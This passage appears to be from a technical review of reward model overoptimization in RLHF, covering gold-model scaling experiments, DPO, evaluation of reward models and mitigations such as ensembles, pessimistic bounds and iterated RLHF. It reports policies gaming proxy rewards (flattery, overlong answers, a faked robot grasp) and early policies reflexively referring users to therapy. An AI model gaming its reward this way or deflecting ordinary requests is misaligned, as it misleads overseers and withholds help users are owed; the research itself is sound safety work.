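Measuring how far a search can go before the true reward falls requires scoring thousands of optimized responses, and human judgments on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preference labels, and the search maximized the smaller models' scores, the proxy rewards. In this setup, overoptimization means that the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls.

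### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs by marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-N or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

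One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of the three. Because results for a single prompt are this erratic, the curves below show averages over many prompts.

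On average, the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They used the square root because a small change in a policy raises the reward roughly in proportion to the change, but raises the KL divergence in proportion to its square. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gold reward, measured from its starting average, fit these formulas:

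best-of-N: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. By 60,000 draws, it has fallen to 1.16.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then extended the search to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. It extrapolated well from small divergences to larger ones, but they had used the full curves to choose it. It also can't be right for very small changes, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy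 reward, the only reward a developer normally sees.

### Why noise alone does not explain the decline

Suppose a proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward and the error are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that in this case the shrinkage formula for the optimizer's curse gives the average gold reward at each proxy score. If the error has a third of the variance of the gold reward, the weight in the formula is 0.75, so the gold reward rises by 0.75 on average for each rise of 1 in the proxy score. The proxy score overstates the gain, but more optimization always increases the average gold reward. Independent errors confined to a narrow range have much the same effect. In the experiments the gold reward fell, so the proxies must have had some other kind of error.

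Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality could make the gold reward decline, because the highest scores would then come almost entirely from error. But under best-of-N they could lower it no further than its starting average, because a better response would always be at least as likely to win as a worse one. The fitted best-of-N curve falls below the starting average once d exceeds α/β. If the formula holds that far, the proxies must systematically overrate some bad responses.

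Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. The main experiment measured the decline but did not isolate its cause.

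### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold reward began to fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fit every proxy size, and β fell steadily as the proxies grew. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move the peak far. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

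More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward, while training four times on the same ones didn't. The policy's size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

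Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The penalty also made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. The runs without a KL penalty still had some restraint, because PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy.

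KL divergence was also a poor way to compare the two search methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. A policy can increase the divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that works for best-of-N is therefore a poor guide to when to stop reinforcement learning.

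### Two reward models from separate human data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested for overoptimization by splitting a set of human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and also scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. The experiments covered seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization.

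The split detects errors that differ between the halves, including the random error from a finite sample, but it can't detect errors that the two models share. If annotators in both halves favored flattery, both models would reward it, and their scores would agree while the policy became more flattering. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive for this reason. Agreement up to 150,000 samples therefore doesn't establish that the policy was improving throughout.

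Bai and colleagues also saw overoptimization directly in the responses. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness, where a refusal or stock reply scores well, and too little for helpfulness.

### The same decline without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β and solves it for the reward r:

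r(x, y) = β·ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses. Training can therefore adjust the policy until these implied rewards fit the recorded choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, the strength of the KL penalty, for each. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, and further training made them worse. The 1-billion-parameter models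 began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula from the gold-model experiment fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-N formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they are not enough to tell which of the two formulas is right.

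Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose π_ref gives A, B and C equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between A and B, one won by each. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives A and B half the time each and a policy that gives C 99.8% of the time and A and B 0.1% each both reach that minimum, although the data contain no judgment of C. In a small simulation with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

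### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

The gold-model experiment showed that more comparisons help, but it produced no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There are many possible responses, and their true rewards are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees the results of M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, then picks a suitable response. The reference policy ignores rewards, so it earns μ on average. If the learner's policy has a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, its average gain Δ over μ satisfies

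Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from the entropy inequality behind the PAC-Bayes bounds. Apply it to f = t(reward − μ) for some t > 0. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response is an ordinary normal draw, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then gives

tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Bai and colleagues found that the learned reward grew roughly in proportion to √K during much of training. They guessed that this line might be an upper limit, and in this model it is. Best-of-1,000 with perfect scores gains 3.24σ, close to the limit of 3.44σ.

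The limit from M comes from counting the compared responses. There are at most 2M, so on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The learner has no information about any response outside the comparisons, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The learner therefore gains at most the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of (reward − μ) among the suitable compared responses, or zero if none is positive. With 1 + 2pM in place of N, the steps that gave the limit of σ√(2 ln N) on the optimizer's curse give Δ ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both halves of the proof hold whether the comparisons are exact or follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

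Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the limit. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them all. For a new prompt, it draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and returns the highest ranked. When K and p√M are large, the method gains about σ√(2·min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Since ln √M is half of ln M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. With noisy labels, ranking each response by its share of wins eventually works as well.

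The formula implies that data has steeply diminishing returns. If p = 0.01, the limit is 4.17σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.69σ with 3 million. Doubling the limit would require raising 1 + 2pM to the fourth power.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget for optimization that grows like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify ten times as many draws. But their construction gets its full gain from a budget of only about ln(p√(2M)), which would justify √10, or about 3.2, times as many draws for the same increase in comparisons. The theory doesn't determine where between these two rates the best one lies.

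The theorem does not imply that the true reward falls when K is too large. The proxy in the construction is the posterior mean of each reward given the comparisons, so its average prediction is correct for any policy the learner chooses. Optimizing further against such a proxy brings no benefit but does no harm. The true reward can fall only if the proxy rates some responses higher than the data justify, as trained reward models do.

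### Testing the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 600 responses from a fixed language model and paired them, which gave 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding whole prompts to increase M. They ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

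In each setting, they fit a + b√(ln M) to the peak gold rewards of ten proxies. With exact labels and the smallest proxy size, the fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 when √M replaced √(ln M) and 0.571 when M did. R² was 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxies and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter ones. Reweighting the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave nearly the same figures. When they instead sampled labels from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, about a third of the labels changed and R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

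These results are strong evidence that the peak grows roughly logarithmically with data, but weaker evidence for the square root. A plain ln M scored 0.990 in the first setting, and did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxies with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart in this range because, once each has its own a and b, they differ by only about 2% of their total rise. But the square root predicted significantly better for the larger proxies with exact labels.

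The experiment also departs from the model behind the theorem. In the model, comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared, but every evaluation prompt was new, so the proxies succeeded by generalizing. The theory accounts for this only through the single number p. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed and had a longer tail of low scores on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The formula evidently works outside its assumptions, but its good fit doesn't confirm the explanation. The reported fits are for the height of the peak, so they don't test the recommended budget, which depends on where the peak occurs.

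### Whether accuracy predicts the optimized policy's quality

A developer choosing between reward models usually knows their accuracy on a benchmark. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well that accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

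Proxies that agreed with the gold model more often tended to preserve more of the gain. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. These correlations may also overstate the relationship, because all ten models shared an architecture and differed only in how many labels were wrong.

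Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy's error were independent normal noise. The fraction of the proxy's apparent gain that is real would then be

sin²(π·(accuracy − ½)),

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. A proxy that ranks 75% of pairs correctly would keep half its apparent gain, and one that ranks 90% correctly would keep about 90%. The best-of-N results included clear exceptions. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as optimization increased. With another, trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, it fell for nearly every proxy, even at similar levels of accuracy. As in the gold-model experiment, independent noise could not account for the results.

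For best-of-N, the most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones, while for PPO, which moved the policy further, they compared the best responses with middling ones. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, to between 0.65 and 0.69 on most measures.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct, so they didn't need a gold model. For each of 14 public reward models, they fit the best-of-N formula to the true and proxy rewards, up to N = 1,024. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve, so a value of 0 means that the curves coincide. This measure takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so they looked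 for a test that predicts it and needs fewer runs.

The experiments covered 16 test designs with two language models. The table shows four of these designs and the share of the variation in overoptimization that each explained (r²).

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r², math model | r², general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an early version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
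| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o response in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the top row comes from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the incorrect responses tended to be much longer, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. In the bottom row, a reward model passed a problem only if it scored all three correct responses above all three incorrect ones.

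The top r² is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of 16 designs using 14 reward models is subject to the optimizer's curse. Kim and colleagues also found that the designs that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-N were not the best at predicting results under PPO. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for overoptimization but 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. In programming and safety, their approach predicted best-of-16 results better than two existing benchmarks did, although the evidence for safety was weak.

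Accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out poor reward models, but it doesn't show how far a developer can safely optimize a good one. It is even less informative for DPO. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurately a model's implied rewards predicted human choices and how good its summaries were.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is itself a reward model and makes errors. If a search finds a bad response that both the gold model and the proxy overrate, the experiment records an improvement. Shared errors are likely when both models come from the same family, as in the original experiment, and Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human judges. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain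 that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture. The difference in size makes the proxies imperfect, but it doesn't make their errors resemble those they would make in predicting human preferences.

Gold-model experiments also leave out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The judges relied on how the grasp looked, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded the fake grasp. Bai and colleagues observed that their annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. They also found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, so it isn't obvious whose judgment a gold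 model should represent.

Experiments with human judges are rarer. Bai and colleagues had annotators compare policies from different stages of training. The policies improved, but the ratings didn't match the reward models' predictions. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) say that running full training for every reward model is prohibitively expensive, so they predict the results from cheaper tests. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compares such tests with human votes on language models after DPO training. Average performance across tests with checkable answers tracked the human ranking well, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. Human votes avoid the gold model's errors, but they can't reveal a mistake that most voters make, such as trusting a link without opening it.

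## Experiments that try to prevent overoptimization

The theorems on learned reward models give the bound V̂(π) − V(π) ≤ ε√C(π), which suggests several ways to make a search safer. A developer can lower the scores of responses on which the reward model is likely to be wrong, or restrict the search to policies near π_ref, which limits C(π). The developer can also collect new labels on the optimized policy's responses, so that ε measures the error on text the policy now produces.

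Researchers have tried all of these, usually with a gold model or checkable answers as the true reward. In most experiments, they plot true reward against the amount of optimization. If the curve stops falling, the search found no serious error within the range tested. A valid bound would be a stronger guarantee because it would hold for every policy the search could reach, including those that only a longer search would find.

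### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. They combined the five scores for a response by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

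With ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, gold reward did not decline under best-of-N, up to 12,500 draws, when the ensemble used its lowest score or a variance penalty. It did decline with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. All three ensemble methods beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single reward model with three scoring layers, which uses fewer computing resources, also reduced overoptimization under PPO.

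The lowest score in an ensemble is a valid lower bound only if, for every response, at least one member doesn't overrate that response. Suppose a bad response is worth 0.2, and the five models score it 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. A good response is worth 0.8, and the models score it 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The bad response has the higher mean (0.91 against 0.80) and the higher minimum (0.89 against 0.60). With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty subtracts 0.01 from the good response and only 0.0001 from the bad one.

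Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors in real ensembles. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members removes independent errors but not a shared bias, so the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average. The ensemble experiments produced better curves, but a bound would require an assumption about shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues' results contradict.

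### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and penalize responses that look unfamiliar. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response at one layer, a list of numbers T(x, y).
2. Train a second network, P, to predict T(x, y) on ordinary responses sampled from the language model. This requires prompts but no human labels.
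3. Under best-of-N, return the response with the highest value of r̂(x, y) − λ·‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

P predicts well on text like its training data and usually worse on unusual text, so its error measures how unfamiliar the text is. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such errors as a bonus to encourage exploration. Yu and colleagues use the error as a penalty instead, to discourage unfamiliar text.

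The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an open reward model called OASST. P's training responses all came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The other tests were MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
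|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On BigBench-Hard, plain best-of-512 was almost always wrong, and selecting by the penalty alone was right twice as often as combining it with the reward model's scores. All the methods return the same response at N = 1, so a single draw can't have been right much more than 17% of the time. Choosing the most familiar response, as the penalty alone does, therefore helped, and adding the reward model's scores undid much of the gain. Yu and colleagues attribute this to superficial patterns that the reward model favors on problems unlike its training data. Selecting by the penalty alone ignores the estimated rewards, so it resembles the imitation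 that very wide lower bounds produce.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked first, out of 1,000 responses, a long, incorrect solution that did not follow the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th place to first. A rule that discarded badly formatted answers might have achieved part of the improvement.

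r̂ − λ·‖P − T‖² is a lower bound on the true reward only if the penalty is at least as large as the reward model's overestimate. The experiments give little reason to expect that. Larger predictors cut the training error from about 0.25 to 0.13 but gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4% and 80.2%) than the simpler ones (81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become too good at reconstructing unusual responses. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the predictor's design as well as on the response. Accuracy at N = 512 also depended on the penalty's weight, rising from 72.5% to 81.0% as the penalty's share of the combined score rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

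The theorem covers a simplified case in which rewards are linear and responses follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that the reward model is correct about every feature that affects the true reward, so its errors come only from irrelevant features. Under further conditions on the predictor, the response chosen with the penalty becomes nearly as good as the best of the N draws as N grows. A reward model that overrates flattery could violate these assumptions. If the language model often flatters, flattering responses are familiar and get only a small penalty.

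### Confidence bounds for a linear reward

A statistical confidence interval comes closer to the theory of pessimism. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features φ(x, y). They extend the Bradley–Terry formula by multiplying each score difference by a reliability factor, which depends on the annotator's age, education and other characteristics. Fitting both parts to n comparisons gives a standard error for each response's score, and the lower bound is

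r̂(x, y) − 1.96·√(φᵀSφ/n),

where S estimates how uncertain the fitted weights are. In simulations with three features and 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals for four fixed prompt-response pairs contained the true reward 94.9% to 95.3% of the time. With 200 comparisons, coverage was between 91.7% and 94.3%.

Unlike the ensemble and prediction-error experiments, these simulations directly test whether the intervals are valid. But they test one response at a time, and a search requires bounds that hold for all candidates at once. If 128 candidates come from a language model that had no access to the preference labels, a union bound raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 3.55. Reinforcement learning can reach any response, so the bound must hold for every possible feature vector φ. The largest error, in standard errors, is then the length of a vector with one random coordinate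 per feature. With the 2,048 features that Liu and colleagues use for language models, the 95th percentile of that length is about 46, so the margin would have to be more than 20 times as wide as for a single response. Their regret theorem also uses a bound on all the weights together, with a multiplier that depends on the number of features.

The language-model test used a reward model trained on about 34,000 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators in 75 countries. The test covered 805 prompts, with 128 generated answers to each, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward for the selected answers. Choosing by the lower bound gave a higher gold reward than choosing by the estimate at each N tested, but the differences were small. The averages were 299.8 and 294.7 at N = 40, and 249.7 and 244.3 at N = 128. Both methods lost about 50 points between those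 two values of N, so the lower bound improved the choice slightly without reducing overoptimization.

A plausible reason is that the interval accounts only for random error, and not for a true reward that isn't linear in the chosen features or a bias that annotators share. The simulations generated their data from the assumed model, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

### Ensembles in direct preference optimization

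Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to penalize, but each trained policy implies a reward for every response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the lowest-score idea to these implied rewards. Its method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each. It then adjusts the policies to a common zero point and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

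Separate data make the members' random errors independent, unlike those of reward models trained on the same comparisons. Suppose each member has at least a one-in-four chance of not overrating a particular response. The chance that all L members overrate it is then at most 0.75^L, which becomes tiny as L grows. Barla and colleagues prove that the implied rewards give valid lower bounds for all prompts and responses at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

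L ≥ 3.5·ln(XA²/δ),

where X is the number of prompts and A the number of possible responses to each. The resulting regret bound depends on how well the data cover one good policy, and using the method doesn't require knowing which policy generated the data. However, the bound grows with the square root of X and in proportion to A, so it is useful only when both are small.

With 1,000 prompts, 10 possible responses to each and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 51 members, but the language-model experiments worked best with two or three. If each of three members has a 75% chance of overrating a response, all three overrate it up to 42% of the time. The large experiments also applied the minimum one token at a time, because applying it to whole responses was slow. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the results below.

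Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on comparisons that GPT-4 had scored, then measured how often each trained model's answers beat the initial model's on an automatic test. Under ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With enough ensemble members, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level. At each method's best point in training, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for a χ²-penalized version of DPO. Adding more members eventually hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each member had less data to learn from. Stopping DPO when its average loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't select the best model.

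A small simulation shows one advantage of PEPO over the χ² penalty. The policy that generated the data chose the best of three actions 93% of the time, but π_ref chose it only 0.025% of the time. The χ²-penalized method treated the best action as uncertain because it was rare under π_ref, and picked a worse one. PEPO found the best action once the dataset was large enough. However, the members of PEPO's ensemble share a base model and get their labels from GPT-4, so training them on separate data doesn't protect against GPT-4 preferences that people don't share.

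### Limiting how far the search moves

The usual way to restrict the search is a KL penalty. In the original gold-model experiment, it had much the same effect as early stopping. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization of a single reward model but noticeably lowered the final gold reward. When the policy was optimized against an ensemble, using either the lowest score or the variance penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough and lowered the final gold reward by almost nothing.

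Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism, their χ²-penalized alternative to best-of-N, on GSM8K, on a harder set of math problems called MATH, and on the math and chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They combined four language models with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated 20,000 responses and drew repeated subsamples from them.

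On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, OASST, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the learned reward kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose steadily with N when β was tuned, and its learned reward leveled off at a value that depended on β. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of one language model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 draws, as a percentage of the accuracy of a single response.

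| Task and method | OASST | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, χ² penalty | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, χ² penalty | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH, χ² penalty | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The χ² penalty did better than best-of-N in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-N lowered accuracy and the penalty kept it about where it started. With better reward models, best-of-N was still very useful at 8,192 draws. The answers in these tests were either right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that a well-chosen N does nearly as well as any method in that case.

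The comparison also favors the penalty because it used the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N. A developer who could tune β on problems with known answers could tune N the same way. Yu and colleagues note that the method had trouble beating best-of-N at its best N. They attribute this to the penalty treating all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them.

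The proven bound on InferenceTimePessimism's regret depends on ε and C(π⋆), and a developer who chooses β by its results still doesn't know either one. The experiments also departed from the analyzed procedure by using the same responses to set the acceptance rule and to sample the answer. The runs with varying N returned the best-of-N response when the procedure accepted nothing. The steady curves agree with the theorem, but a developer can't infer from them how low the true reward could go on a new task.

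### New labels where the policy has moved

New comparisons can correct the errors that a search has found. π_ref gives the worthless response from the earlier example once in 1,000 draws, so only about two of 1,000 pairs from π_ref would compare it with a different response. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, so about 465 of 1,000 pairs from that policy would do so. Labels on those pairs would soon lower its score. Repeating this process after each search is called iterated RLHF, and Bai and colleagues used it in training Anthropic's early assistant.

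In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured overoptimization over four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better of each pair. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it with PPO. They ran most settings eight times.

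The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time:

- **Round 1:** The gold reward collapsed as optimization continued, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200.
- **Rounds 2 and 3:** The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence.
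- **Round 4:** The gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence, but the improvement over round 3 was small and some overoptimization remained.

No other design eliminated the remaining overoptimization. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards diverged again once the policy's responses differed enough from those in the training data.

Pooling changes the amount of data as well as where it comes from. By round 4, the reward model had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so the source of the comparisons must matter too. Comparing four rounds with a single round of 4,000 comparisons from the original policy would separate the two effects more clearly.

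Restarting the policy each round was important. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in round 2, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Its responses had become less varied, which gave later training less to learn from. Starting each round from a policy partway between the old and new ones led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly didn't recover. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave little benefit over using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, however, using either the mean or the lowest score came close to matching the results of pooling the data by round 4.

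The change-of-measure inequality gives a bound, which Wolf and colleagues don't derive, for the policies that supplied the data. If k policies contribute equally to the pool, each response is at least 1/k as common in the pool as it is under any one of them. Each policy's coverage coefficient relative to the pool is therefore at most k, and the new reward model's error in estimating that policy's value is at most ε√k, where ε is its error on the pooled responses. After four rounds, this limit is 2ε. A developer who used the new reward model to choose among those four policies would have regret of at most 4ε relative to the best of them. But the limit doesn't cover the new policy optimized at the end of each round of iterated RLHF, because that policy supplied none of the comparisons.

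The experiment also assumes that the new labels are correct, because the gold model both produces the labels and measures the result. If human annotators preferred flattery in every round, new labels wouldn't correct that preference.

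## Surveys, simulations and deployed systems

Gold-model experiments can detect overoptimization because researchers can check one score against a second. People who choose prices, medical treatments or software updates usually have no second score. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how researchers measure an optimized policy's benefit in that situation.

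### A survey of published improvements

Bastani and colleagues searched *Management Science*, a leading operations research journal, for papers from 2015 to 2024 on estimation and optimization. The search returned 875, which GPT-5.2 narrowed to 111 based on their titles and abstracts. The researchers then read the full texts. In 55 papers, the authors fitted a model to historical data, used it to optimize a decision, and presented the improvement as a main result.

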